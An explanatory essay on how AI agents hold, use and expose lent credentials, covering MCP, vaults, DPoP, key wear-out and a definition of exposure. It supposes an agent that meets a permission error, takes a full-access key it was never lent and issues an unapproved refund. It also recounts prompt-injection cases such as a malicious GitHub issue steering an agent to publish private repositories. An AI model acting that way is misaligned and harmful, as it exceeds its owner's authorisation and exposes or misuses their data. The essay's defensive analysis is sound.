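# Using a credential versus exposing it: when an AI agent damages a secret it was lent

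## Credentials and how AI agents come to hold them

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a language model and carries out the commands the model writes, one after another, until the task is done. Much of that work happens on other people's services, so the agent's principal, the person or organisation it works for, lends it credentials such as passwords, API keys and tokens. The agent uses a credential when it presents it to the service that accepts it in order to get something done, and exposes it when someone the principal never authorised becomes able to read it.

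A small shop owner might ask a coding agent to deploy the shop's website and lend it an API key for a payment service, which is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the account. In one run, the agent uses the key only to set up the checkout. In another, it also prints the key in the build log, a file that records the deployment steps and that a few outside contractors can read. Both runs produce the same website, but only the second leaves the owner with a key to replace and no easy way to tell whether a contractor kept a copy.

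### What a credential proves

A credential is data that proves to a service who is making a request. The service has no direct way to identify who is at the other end of a connection, so it can only check that the request carries something that only the account holder should be able to supply. The secret is the part of the credential that outsiders must not know for this proof to be reliable. In a login made up of a username and a password, only the password is secret. Almost all of the shop's payment key is secret.

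Usage of the word "secret" varies. The *Glossary* of digital identity from NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that many terms in the field lack one consistent definition. *Secret leakage risks*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, applies "secrets" to whole credentials (API keys, database passwords, certificates). The narrower sense is useful because some keys contain no secret. *API keys*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, whose keys work much like the shop's, describes one such key. Stripe gives each account a publishable key, meant for the code of public web pages. This key identifies the account but cannot create a charge or read account data, so the owner would have lost nothing if the agent had printed it into the log.

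The service that accepts a credential usually also issues it. A Stripe customer, for example, creates a secret key on the company's website after entering a verification code, and Stripe displays a new key for live payments only once. OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account, separates issuing a credential from accepting it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes an authorization server that issues a token once the account's owner has approved, and the program then presents that token to the server that holds the data. An OAuth token is designed for lending because the owner can give the program access without sharing a password.

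A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, whoever has an ordinary secret key can do anything in the account, such as create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. The creator of a restricted key sets its permission for each resource to None, Read or Write, and Stripe recommends these keys especially for AI agents. If the owner tags a key as belonging to an agent, sensitive actions such as payouts and refunds must wait for human review. If the shop's key had Write permission for payments and None for payouts, a contractor who copied it out of the log could not use it to trigger a payout.

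A credential expires when it stops working without anyone having to act. Jones and Hardt advise a lifetime of an hour or less for the tokens they describe. API keys typically last far longer. Revoking a credential means making the service refuse it from then on, which Stripe's website confusingly labels "expire". Rotating a credential means issuing a new one, moving every dependent system to it and revoking the old one. A program gets the same error, "invalid_token", whether its token has expired or been revoked, whereas a token with too narrow a scope produces "insufficient_scope".

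### Bearer tokens and keys that stay on a device

A bearer token works for anyone who holds a copy of it. RFC 6750 (Jones and Hardt), the internet standard for bearer tokens, defines them as tokens that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. API keys and personal access tokens, which users of services such as GitHub generate so that programs can act for them, work the same way.

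Whether an agent only uses a token or also exposes it can depend on which part of the request carries it. The client puts the token in a header of its request, and the server checks it and answers. Every legitimate use therefore sends the full secret across the network. This is harmless as long as the connection is encrypted and the client has verified which server it is connected to, and Jones and Hardt require both. If the client puts the token in the web address instead, browsers and servers may record it in histories and logs, so Jones and Hardt advise against this.

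Restricting where requests may come from weakens the bearer property somewhat. Stripe lets an account holder attach an access policy to a key, such as one that blocks requests from IP addresses not on a list. A contractor with a copy of the shop's key could then use it only from one of the listed addresses.

Many websites now offer passkeys in place of passwords. A passkey, as *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes it, is a pair of keys for one particular site. The user's device holds the private key, often in secure hardware. At login the site sends a fresh challenge, the device signs it without sending the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. Someone who finds the signature in a log can't use it to log in, because the site will not issue that challenge again. A related technique, DPoP, ties an OAuth token to a key that the client holds, so a thief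 with only the token cannot use it.

Agents cannot simply adopt passkeys, because each use requires a human gesture, which an unattended program cannot supply. Ganesan proposes an equivalent for agents, in which a separate program keeps the keys in secure hardware and signs on the agent's behalf. The design has not yet been fully implemented, so its security has been argued for but not tested. Even in theory, it protects the keys from copying more thoroughly than from misuse (use the principal did not authorise). An attacker who plants instructions in text the agent reads can still steer the agent towards any action within its permissions.

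### Where agents get their credentials

In practice coding agents mostly inherit whatever is lying around. Ganesan lists the usual contents of a developer's machine: an SSH key for logging in to servers, a GitHub personal access token, a profile for a cloud provider, a token for publishing software packages. (An SSH key does not cross the network either, but it commonly sits in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the key.)

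Other credentials arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between AI applications and outside services. A program called an MCP server makes the calls to a service. Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025), writing in *Threat Research* for the identity company Okta, traced the route on a developer's machine. When the user starts the application, it launches the MCP server and passes the server the necessary keys from a local configuration file. When they tried an MCP server for GitHub, it stopped with an error if the file contained no access token. They also found that any user of the same machine could read the default configuration files of three popular applications, Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code.

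MCP has supported OAuth since a March 2025 revision. However, *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) reports that many tools still ask the user for a long-term API key because some of the services behind MCP servers do not support OAuth themselves.

Ganesan's figures on how common this is come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security company Astrix. Skverer collected 5,205 open-source GitHub repositories and reported that 88% of servers need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. Of the API keys, 79% reach the server through environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

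These numbers are less reliable than they look. Skverer used a language model to sort the servers into categories from each repository's README file, the introductory text for human visitors, and did not examine the servers' code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the sample is nearer 3,600 servers than 5,205. For another 26.4% of servers, the README mentioned credentials but the model could not tell which type. That share, the 53% and the 8.5% add up to 88%, so all three seem to be percentages of all servers. Among the servers whose credential type the model did identify, static credentials outnumber OAuth by about six to one. The sample also favours popular repositories and is a poor guide to servers that companies run themselves. Winterford and colleagues point out, for instance, that Atlassian's hosted server accepts only OAuth.

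Astrix sells products for this problem and the count dates from October 2025, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the direction is probably right, because a six-to-one gap would remain even with a good deal of misclassification. Winterford and colleagues also found a similar pattern among third-party plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff: 75% supported API keys, 20% a username and password, and 5% an OAuth flow.

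### The agent loop and its copy points

A key in an environment variable is available to the agent's programs, but it is not necessarily in the text the model receives. Whether it is depends on the agent's loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At each step, the program around the model assembles the context, which is the text the model works from. The context contains instructions, a list of tools, the user's request and everything that has happened so far. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. The program runs the command, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

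For the shop's payment key, each stage offers a chance of another copy:

1. The owner supplies the key. In an environment variable or a configuration file it stays out of the context. If the owner pastes it into the chat, it is in the context from the first step.
2. The program sends the context to the model. When the model runs on a provider's servers, any key in the context leaves the owner's machine. For Claude Code, a rival coding agent, Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers, and five years for consumers who let the company use their data to improve its models.
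3. The model writes a command. It can refer to the key by the variable's name, in which case the shell fills in the value and the model need never see it. It can also write the key out in full, in the command or in a source file, if the key is already in its context.
4. The program runs the command. The key goes to the payment service, which is ordinary use. The same command may also write the key into the build log or an error message.
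5. The output returns to the context. If the command printed the key, the model now has it. Codex sends the conversation history again with each new request, so one careless print can travel to the provider many times over.
6. The program stores a transcript. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic explains that these files are plain text, that the program keeps them for 30 days by default and that only the operating system's file permissions protect them. Any credential that a command prints ends up there too.

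Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, add the agent's long-term memory stores to the list. They worry that most of these systems were designed to store and retrieve text, which is the opposite of what a secret needs. Copying a secret does not always expose it, however. A transcript that only the shop's owner can open keeps the secret among the people who were supposed to have it, while the contractors' build log makes it available to others.

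An agent can also use a credential without ever holding it. Kenney and colleagues describe a vault for their own company's product in which the model names the service it needs and a trusted component outside the agent's reach attaches the credential to the request. In their 16 checks, a request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it contained no credential, and they found no trace of the key in the environment variables, in twelve usual file locations or at three websites that send back whatever they receive. A connection to another service failed because the vault sent the key in a header and that provider required it elsewhere in the request, but nothing leaked. The test was small, was run by the product's vendor and did not include a standard benchmark of attacks on agents. The principle is also used elsewhere. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy handles the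 login to GitHub, and the user's GitHub credentials never enter the machine where the agent works.

Skverer's remedy is a wrapper that Astrix released. It fetches the secret from a vault when an MCP server starts and places it in the server's environment variables. This is an improvement because the configuration file no longer contains the key, but code that can read the server's environment can still read the key.

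A vault also doesn't change what the key permits. Kenney and colleagues scored the risk of an over-privileged connection at 20 out of 25 without their vault and 15 with it. These scores are their own judgments, but the reasoning is sound, because a token with write access keeps that access wherever it is stored. If the shop's key allows refunds, the agent can issue them without seeing the key.

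## What using a credential consumes

While the shop's agent sets up the checkout, it may send the payment key to the payment service hundreds of times. Only the owner, the machine the agent runs on, and the payment service hold the key, both before the first call and after the last. At each call, the service compares the key in the request with its own record and carries out the request if they match. The comparison changes neither copy, so the key works as well on the last call as on the first.

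A secret can prove something only because outsiders don't know it. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the secret to them, so it works as well afterward as it did before. A key isn't used up when a service accepts it, unlike a train ticket, which is used up when an inspector punches it.

### What comes out of the account

Using a credential does consume other resources. Each call counts against the account's rate limit, which caps requests over a short period, and its quota, which caps the total over a longer one, such as a month. The rate limit recovers within seconds or minutes, and the quota resets when its period ends. Many services also charge by the call or by the amount of work, and that money does not come back. The service usually logs each request too, which takes up storage, but the owner may need the log later to find out what the agent did.

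Using a key usually consumes the account's resources, not the key's. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and uses up the month's quota in a day, a new key would not help the owner, because it would draw on the same quota (unless the service sets a separate limit for each key). By contrast, the contractors' copy of the key in the build log means the owner needs a new key even if the quota is untouched.

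The loop is still damage, which here means a loss of value that the task did not require and that someone must pay to put right. The few hundred calls needed to set up the checkout are ordinary wear, the foreseeable consumption from using something as intended. The difference can be expensive, and Kenney and colleagues list high-cost calls, along with transfers and deletions, among the actions that should need a person's approval. But neither the loop nor the setup reveals the key to an outsider.

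### Credentials that do wear out

Some credentials are used up when they are used. An OAuth refresh token, for example, can stop working after a single use. Access tokens expire quickly, so a program often also receives a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. RFC 9700 (2025), the OAuth security guidance from the internet standards body IETF, describes a practice called refresh token rotation. With each new access token, the server also issues a new refresh token and stops accepting the previous refresh token. For public clients, which are programs such as phone apps that cannot keep a secret of their own, the IETF requires either rotation or a refresh token that works only with a key the client holds.

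When refresh tokens are rotated, reuse of an old one is a sign of possible theft. If a thief copies a refresh token and both the thief and the owner's program try to use it, whoever comes second presents a token that the server has already retired. The server cannot determine which of them is the thief, so it revokes the refresh token that is still active, and the owner has to approve the program again. An agent could trigger this by accident. If two copies of the shop's agent start from the same stored refresh token and both try to renew it, this matches the pattern of a theft, and the server may cut off both. The IETF also recommends that a refresh token expire when the client has not used it for some time.

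A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching private key approved a message. In a stateful hash-based signature scheme, each private key can make only a fixed number of signatures. *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the US government's rules for two such schemes, which should remain secure even against large quantum computers. In both, the private key is a set of one-time keys, each of which may sign only one message. One of the schemes, LMS, arranges the one-time keys in a tree of height 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25, so a single tree allows between 2^5 = 32 and 2^25 = 33,554,432 signatures.

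To see why each key works only once, it helps to follow a signature through:

1. The signer reduces the message to a short fingerprint and writes it as a row of digits, say from 0 to 15.
2. For each digit, the one-time key contains a secret starting value x. The public key contains the result of applying a hash function H, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, to x 15 times.
3. To sign the digit 3, the signer publishes the result of applying H to x three times. The verifier applies H another 12 times and compares the result with the public key.
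4. Anyone can apply H once more to this value and get a valid signature on the digit 4. To prevent this, the signer also signs a checksum, which is the sum of 15 minus each digit. Raising a digit of the fingerprint lowers the checksum, and a forger could sign the lower checksum only by reversing H.

Cooper and colleagues give an example with the digits 6, 3, 15, 1, 14, 9, 0 and 11, whose checksum is 61. For the digit 0, the signer applies H zero times, so the signature on that digit is the starting value x itself. Since x is part of the private key, a correct signature can reveal part of the key.

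x needs to stay secret only as long as a proof depends on it, so publishing it here does not contradict the claim that use and exposure are different things. Once the signer has retired the one-time key, no later signature relies on x, and its publication has used up only the one signature the key was meant to provide. If the signer uses the key again, an attacker can start each chain from the lower of the two signed digits, including the checksum digits, and forging signatures becomes feasible.

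To prevent reuse, Cooper and colleagues require the signing device to move on to the next one-time key, and record this in permanent storage, before it releases the signature. Many operating systems delay writing files to permanent storage. If the power fails before the write finishes, the device restarts with the old record and may use the same key twice. Restoring an old backup carries the same risk. The IETF's *Hash-based Signatures*, a 2026 draft, offers guidance on managing the record and its backups.

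These schemes suit devices that need signed software updates for decades. If a manufacturer has a key that can make only 32 signatures and lets an agent sign four releases a year, the key lasts eight years, which is ordinary wear. If the agent signs 20 test builds in an afternoon, it wastes five years' supply, and the manufacturer has a loss to make good even though the key was never exposed.

Encryption keys can wear out because each use adds a small risk. AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and detects tampering, needs a key and a nonce for each encryption. The nonce is a number that must not repeat under the same key. If one does repeat, an attacker may be able to forge messages. NIST's standard for the method, SP 800-38D (2007), calls preventing repeats almost as important as keeping the key secret. It allows at most a 2^-32 chance of repetition, or about one in 4.3 billion. For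 software that picks nonces at random, the standard also limits each key to 2^32 encryptions.

Among n encryptions there are about n²/2 pairs, and two random 96-bit nonces match with probability 2^-96, so the chance that any pair matches is about n²/2^97. At n = 2^32 this is 2^-33, half of what the standard permits. Doubling n to 2^33 raises it to 2^-31, twice the permitted chance. A server that encrypts a thousand messages a second reaches the limit of 2^32 encryptions in about 50 days.

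The wear comes from picking nonces at random. The 2^32 limit does not apply to software that builds each 96-bit nonce from a device number and a counter, because the nonces never repeat as long as the counter works. Participants at two workshops called the limit a significant problem because busy applications have to change keys so often, according to NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025). In its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST proposes a wider variant with 192-bit nonces and asks whether 2^64 encryptions per key would be enough. No draft of that standard exists yet. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2023) warns that excessive use of one key can help an attacker against the whole family of methods that includes AES-GCM.

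The shop's API key does not wear out in this way, even though the connection that carries it may use AES-GCM. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, derives new encryption keys for each connection, so a billion calls would wear out many connection keys but not the API key.

### Lifetimes set by the calendar

NIST also suggests a maximum period of use for each type of key, called its cryptoperiod. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), in its latest draft, suggests no more than one or two years for a private authentication key and about one to three years for a private signature key. For a key that encrypts other keys, the period depends on how heavily its owner uses it. The suggested period is a day or a week if the key protects very large numbers of keys in a short time, and up to two years if it protects only a few.

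Barker and Barker explain that their figures for authentication keys depend more on how well the owner controls access to a key than on the strength of the cryptography, so the figures don't show that these keys wear out. They prefer one year to two mainly because someone is more likely to gain unauthorised access within two years than within one. A key that sat unused for two years would carry much of the same risk. The lifetime is a precaution against unnoticed exposure, and Barker and Barker present the figures as rough orders of magnitude.

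All of these limits are known before an agent starts work: one exchange for a rotating refresh token, 32 signatures for the smallest tree, 2^32 encryptions, a year or two. This consumption is ordinary wear, because a counter or calendar shows how much is left and the owner can plan and budget for a replacement. By contrast, the shop's owner could not have scheduled the key's appearance in the build log, and no counter shows how many contractors have read the key there.

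Heavy use puts even an API key at risk, because each call is another opportunity for a copy to end up in the wrong place. If each call had a one in 100,000 chance (an invented figure) of writing the key into a log that outsiders can read, the chance of at least one such copy after 10,000 calls would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10%. In the other 90% of cases, the key would be exactly as good as it was before the first call. More careful handling can also bring the chance per call close to zero, but it can't raise the limit on a key that allows only 32 signatures.

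### Misuse without exposure, and exposure without misuse

Whether the principal authorised an agent's use of a credential is a separate question from whether an outsider can read the secret afterwards. All four combinations of answers occur.

| | No outsider can read the secret | An outsider can read the secret |
|---|---|---|
| **The principal authorised the use** | The shop's agent sets up the checkout with the payment key. | A user logs in as intended, but a faulty redirect sends the password on to another application. |
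| **The principal did not authorise the use** | Text planted in a GitHub issue leads an agent to publish private files with the token it already has. | A worm steals developers' publishing tokens and uses them to spread. |

A faulty redirect can expose a password during a legitimate login. With OAuth, the user types the password into the authorization server's page, and the application requesting access is never supposed to see it. The server then sends the browser back to the application. If it uses status code 307, the browser resends the user's last request to the application, including the form data that contains the password. The login works and the user has done nothing wrong, but the application can now read the password. The IETF therefore forbids 307 for such redirects and recommends 303, which makes the browser drop the form data.

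The GitHub case, from 2025, is one of five incidents that Ganesan summarises. Someone wrote a malicious issue in a public repository. An agent connected to GitHub through MCP read it, followed the instructions, read the user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. One token covered every repository the user could reach, so GitHub accepted each request as valid. The user had never wanted any of this, which makes it misuse, but Ganesan's account mentions no leak of the token itself. The attacker got the files and not the means to fetch more of them directly. (If the private files had themselves contained credentials, the pull request would have exposed those.)

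Kenney and colleagues connect this pattern to the "confused deputy", a problem Norm Hardy described in 1988. A program with broad authority uses it to carry out instructions from someone who lacks that authority. The service checks whether the token permits an action but has no information about whether the principal wanted that action.

An agent can misuse a credential without an attacker being involved. Suppose the shop's agent has a restricted key, gets an "insufficient_scope" error when it tries to issue a refund, and finds a full-access key that the owner once left in the project folder. It writes a command that passes the key from the file straight to the payment service. The owner never lent the agent this key and might have refused the refund. But if the command prints nothing, no outsider has learned the key, and the key still works as it did before.

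The worm in the last cell, Shai-Hulud, did both kinds of harm in 2025 and 2026. It stole tokens for GitHub and for npm, a registry of software packages, and then republished itself inside packages that the victims maintained. A credential can also be exposed without being presented to any service, a case the table doesn't cover. In a 2025 attack on users of the developer tool Nx, for example, malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, partly by running the AI tools already installed there to search for secrets.

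If an agent misused a token without exposing it, a new token with the same permissions would be open to the same misuse, so the owner gains more by narrowing the permissions and undoing what the agent did. Revoking the token may still be the fastest way to stop a running agent. It may also be prudent, because an attacker who can make an agent publish files could perhaps also have made it print the token. Unless the owner can rule this out from the logs, the misuse is some evidence of exposure.

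### Using a secret without knowing it

If use and exposure are really separate, an agent should be able to use a secret it cannot read. The vault that Kenney and colleagues built for their company, Corvic, works this way because the component that attaches the key is outside the agent's process. The agent's code receives only a list of connectors, each standing for one outside service, and the vault adds a connector's key only to requests for that connector's host.

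The company tested its own product on 27 September 2026. The testers fixed the expected result of each of the 16 checks in advance, and all came out as expected. A search that finds no key is weak evidence on its own, since a machine without network access would also leak nothing, but the successful call to GitHub showed that the machine had access. Other requests had to arrive without a key. A call to OpenAI's service, made while the GitHub connector was attached, failed because it carried no credential, so the vault was not attaching the GitHub key to every request.

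The request that the code prepared for GitHub had no authorization header, which is the most direct evidence that the key was kept separate from the code. It indicates that the vault adds the key after the request leaves the process. Programs on cloud machines can often get credentials from an internal address, so the testers tried two such addresses to see if they could get around the vault. Neither responded within six seconds.

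The only connector that did not work was for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which requires the key in the web address rather than in a header. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector works separately from the security checks, so a mismatch with a provider's requirements counted as neither a security pass nor a security failure. The obvious fix is to put the key in the web address, where logs may record it. A vault can keep a key away from the agent, but the provider still decides where in the request the key must go.

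The test did not cover redirects, which might carry a key to a different host, or a service that turns hostile after the owner has connected it. The search covered common token formats and could have missed an unusual one. The test also did not verify how the vault encrypts stored tokens. The few hand-picked checks show that the separation works in normal operation, but they provide little evidence about how it would hold up against a determined attacker.

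With the vault, their risk scores generally fall more for exposure of a secret than for its misuse. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, and the score for a key sent to the wrong site or found on the agent's machine falls from 20 to 4. The score for prompt injection, in which planted text steers the agent, falls only from 25 to 12, and the score for an over-privileged connection barely changes.

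### Making a copied token useless

A token in a vault is still a bearer token, as Ganesan points out, and anyone who copied it from there could use it. With DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), the authorization server ties the access token to a pair of keys that the client has created. The client must then sign each request to prove that it holds the private key, much as a device does with a passkey. If the shop's payment service supported DPoP and the agent printed such a token in the build log, the contractors could read the token but not use it. In effect, DPoP moves the secret from the token to the private key, which never has to cross the network. The IETF accepts DPoP as one way to protect the refresh tokens of public clients.

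Ganesan's Agent Authenticator combines DPoP with signing keys in secure hardware. The owner signs a mandate with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the permitted actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. When the agent wants to act, the program running it takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model cannot substitute a different one. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If the action needs approval, the authenticator sends a description to the owner's phone, and the owner's approval covers that one action. The authenticator then signs the request, and the service checks the signature and issues a short-lived, DPoP-protected token.

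Each signature also includes a counter that must go up every time. If a service receives a number that is not higher than the last one, it treats this as a sign that someone has cloned the key and revokes the credential. Using the credential therefore changes the counter, but this makes copies easier to detect and does not weaken the key.

Ganesan judges that the design, which nobody has fully built, would have blocked three of the five incidents, including Shai-Hulud and the theft from Nx users. It would have contained the GitHub case but not prevented it. A mandate could have limited the agent to certain repositories, but planted text could still have misdirected it within those. These are Ganesan's own qualitative judgments, and they are consistent with a design that protects keys better against copying than against misuse.

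Most desktop operating systems also cannot attest which program requested a signature. Malicious software on the same machine could not copy the key, but it might get the authenticator to sign for it. Ganesan relies on human approval to protect the riskiest actions in that situation, but concedes that people may tire of frequent prompts and approve them without reading.

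## When a credential counts as exposed

The agent has exposed the shop's key as soon as any party can read it without the owner's permission. A party can be a person, an organisation, a program or a machine.

A party counts as "able to read" the secret, and so belongs to R(t), only if it could work out the whole secret with feasible effort from material it can already reach, without any further disclosure by someone in P. Without these limits, every secret would count as exposed from the start, because anyone could in principle find the key by trying every possible string, and a good liar might talk the owner into revealing it.

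In the first run of the shop example, P and R(t) both consist of the owner, the agent's machine and the payment service throughout, so the key is never exposed. In the second run, the two sets match until the build command writes the key to the log, which adds the contractors to R(t) but not to P. The key is exposed from that moment, even if no contractor opens the log until a week later. If the owner had decided beforehand that the contractors could hold the key, writing it to the log would not have exposed it to them.

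The definition applies regardless of who caused the exposure or whether they meant to. An owner who emails the key to the wrong address exposes it just as the agent did.

### Compromise and leakage

NIST's closest term to "exposure" is "compromise". Elaine Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020 edition) defines it as the "unauthorized disclosure, modification, substitution or use of sensitive key information". The 2025 draft by Barker and Barker keeps this wording apart from an added comma. The definition is for cryptographic keys, but it applies easily to API keys and passwords.

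Compromise is broader than exposure, which covers only unauthorised disclosure. When an agent followed the malicious GitHub issue and published private files, it used its token without authorisation. The token was therefore compromised in NIST's sense, although no outsider had learned it. Elaine Barker even counts deleting a key as compromising its integrity. So an owner who hears only that a key is "compromised" can't tell whether to replace it, narrow its permissions or restore it from a backup.

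The two definitions nearly agree on disclosure. According to the 2020 edition, an outsider "may know the key" after an unauthorised disclosure, so the opportunity to learn the key is enough for it to count as exposed.

Suspicion alone is enough to require action, even though it is not a compromise under NIST's definition. Barker and Barker also define a "compromised state", which a key enters when someone suspects or confirms a compromise, and the owner must then revoke the key. Some systems let the owner instead suspend the key during an investigation and return it to service if the suspicion proves unfounded, which avoids replacing it needlessly. *Handling secrets*, a standard from the UK tax authority HMRC, also requires that teams be able to rotate a secret after a "known or suspected disclosure".

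Whether a credential has been exposed depends on who could read it, not on whether its owner has evidence to suspect exposure. An owner may reasonably replace a key because the evidence suggests exposure, even if nobody exposed it, or may unknowingly keep using an exposed key.

The rules for web certificates, which tie a public key to a website's name, also treat unauthorised access to a private key as enough to count it as exposed. According to an FAQ from the certificate company SSL.com, a private key is compromised if an unauthorised person has learned its value or has had access to it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, requires certificate holders to report a key compromise as soon as they have reason to believe one has happened. It gives unauthorised access as its example, and neither source requires evidence that anyone used the key.

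*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines credential leakage specifically for agents. A skill is a package of written instructions and code that extends what an agent can do. Under this definition, a credential leaks when it reaches a recipient or channel that the developer has not declared and that the skill does not need for its advertised job.

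This definition relies on the skill's documentation, whereas P relies on the principal's permission. Suppose a weather skill's developer discloses in its instructions that it sends the user's API keys to an analytics firm. Read literally, the definition doesn't count this as a leak, because the developer declared it. But if the user never agreed to it, the firm is outside P and the skill has exposed the keys. The definition covers channels as well as recipients, so under it a skill can leak a key into a log that only its owner reads.

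Chen and colleagues classified skills by a stricter rule than their own definition. When a skill regularly transmitted credentials in normal use, the reviewers accepted a transmission as benign only if the developer had declared it and the skill needed it. Their definition alone would also have allowed a declared transmission that the skill didn't need. The stricter rule is better because a dishonest developer can declare anything.

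Documentation was still a reasonable substitute for P in their study, because the study covered thousands of published skills and had no principal to consult. Their three reviewers also agreed closely on the labels, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). When one agent works for one owner, no substitute is needed because the owner can say who may read the key.

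### Why exposure cannot be undone

Copying a key leaves the original unchanged, so the owner can't tell from the original how many copies exist. If the owner deletes the build log, contractors who never opened the log can no longer read the key and drop out of R(t), but those who kept a copy remain. The owner usually can't tell which contractors kept one.

The set that matters after an exposure is therefore everyone who has been able to read the secret at any time so far:

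E(t) = the union of R(s) over all times s ≤ t

Deleting the log can shrink R(t), but E(t) can only stay the same or grow. Once E(t) contains an outsider, it always will.

In their 2025 draft, Barker and Barker define destroying a key as making all information about its value unrecoverable. An owner can destroy only the copies they can reach. Chen and colleagues, for example, found that credentials developers had removed from their repositories were still present in more than 50 independent copies.

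NIST's life cycle for keys is one-way for the same reason. A key in normal use is in the operational phase, and a compromise moves it permanently to a later one. A suspended key is still in the operational phase, so it can become active again if the owner withdraws the suspicion. Once a key has been copied, the owner can't take the copies back, but can make them useless by having the service refuse the key.

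### Being able to read, having read and having used

Suppose eight contractors can open the build log. Three of them do, and one notices the key and copies it, but nobody uses it. All eight count towards the exposure, even though only one knowingly has the key.

The owner needs different evidence for each of these facts. The log's permission settings show who could open it. An access record, if there is one, shows who did, but not whether they noticed the key among thousands of lines. The payment service's records show every request made with the key. But the key is a bearer token, so a contractor's request may look exactly like the agent's unless the network address or timing distinguishes them.

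The definition relies on whether someone could read the credential because that is usually the only one of these facts the owner can establish with any confidence. A log open to one trusted contractor for a minute and a public web page therefore both count as exposure. They differ in how likely misuse is, so an owner deciding how urgently to act should consider how many outsiders had access and for how long. Those questions concern severity, and the owner can take them up after establishing that an exposure occurred.

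Waiting for signs of use would be worse, because the owner would learn of many exposures only after the money had gone. Elaine Barker calls an undetected compromise the worst kind. Barker also recommends a system that records every access to a key in readable form, which could at least help narrow the list from those who could have read the key to those who did.

### Cases that turn on who can read the secret

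If a key's owner runs a command that prints it only in their own terminal, and no one else can see or record the screen, R(t) doesn't change and the key isn't exposed. If an agent runs the command, the output also enters the model's context. Chen and colleagues count this as leakage because the model can then repeat anything in its context. In one of their cases, a skill for Google Workspace printed its access and refresh tokens, and they confirmed the leak in a sandbox using instructions planted in outside content.

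Under the definition here, the printed key is not exposed as long as everyone who can read the context belongs to P. It is harder to say whether the model's provider belongs to P. An attacker who could trick the agent into sending the key joins R(t) only once the agent sends it. If the attacker counted before then, a key in an environment variable would also be exposed, because the same attacker might trick the agent into printing it. Chen and colleagues label skills that print keys "vulnerable", which is fair, since printing the key removes a step an attacker would otherwise need.

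**A key in a private repository that forty colleagues can read** is normally exposed, even though no one outside the company is involved. A developer may need the repository every day but never need the payment key, and permission to read the repository doesn't imply permission to read the key. HMRC forbids secrets in source code partly so that only the software, and not the engineers, has access to them. Under that policy no engineer belongs to P, so access by a single colleague would be enough to count as exposure.

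A company may decide otherwise. In the 2025 draft, Barker and Barker allow an organisation that owns a signature key to distribute it to employees or devices, who then act as its representatives. If the company had knowingly given the key to all forty, its presence in the repository would add no one to R(t) who wasn't already in P. The company would have to have actually decided to share the key, and a general habit of trusting colleagues would not be enough.

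When a principal pastes a secret into the chat, they normally give the agent permission to read it, so the agent exposes nothing by receiving it. If the principal forgot that other people can see the chat, such as members of a shared workspace, the principal has exposed the secret. If the agent later copies the secret into a source file that forty colleagues can read, the agent has made a new disclosure, and the principal's earlier paste does not excuse it.

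### Cases that turn on how much an outsider can work out

Whether printing the first eight characters of a key exposes it depends on what remains to be guessed. Services often start their keys with a fixed prefix, such as GitHub's "ghp_", and Chen and colleagues used such prefixes to search for credentials. At Stripe, the first eight characters of a secret key for live payments are "sk_live_" for every customer, so printing them reveals the kind of key but none of the secret.

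If the eight characters are random, the length of the rest matters. For a secret with X bits of strength, meaning 2^X equally likely values, Elaine Barker gives the average time for an attack by exhaustive guessing as

2^(X−1) × T

where T is the time for one guess. A random letter or digit has 62 possible values, or about 5.95 bits. A key of 32 random characters that loses eight still has 24, or about 143 bits. That is well above the 112 bits that NIST currently sets as the minimum for protecting data, so the key is not exposed. A 12-character password that loses eight has four left, and an attacker who can test guesses freely needs at most 62^4, or about 14.8 million. The password is exposed.

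Leaking half of a 128-bit key is a less obvious case of exposure. Guessing the other 64 bits would take one machine about 292 years on average at a billion guesses a second, but ten thousand such machines would need about 11 days. Elaine Barker therefore rejects splitting a 128-bit key between two people by giving each of them half the bits. In an acceptable split, one share on its own reveals nothing about the key except possibly its length.

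**A hash of a weak password.** Reversing a hash function is infeasible, but an attacker can instead hash one candidate after another and compare each result with the leaked hash. If the password is on a list of ten million common ones, an attacker making a billion guesses a second will find it within a hundredth of a second. A deliberately slow hash function that takes a tenth of a second per guess raises this to at most 12 days on one processor. That is still feasible, so anyone who can read the hash can work out such a password.

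Finding a random 128-bit key from its hash at the same billion guesses a second would take about 5 × 10^21 years on average, so the hash can be public without exposing the key. NIST's account of compromise includes keys that an unauthorised party has "determined" as well as keys that someone has handed over.

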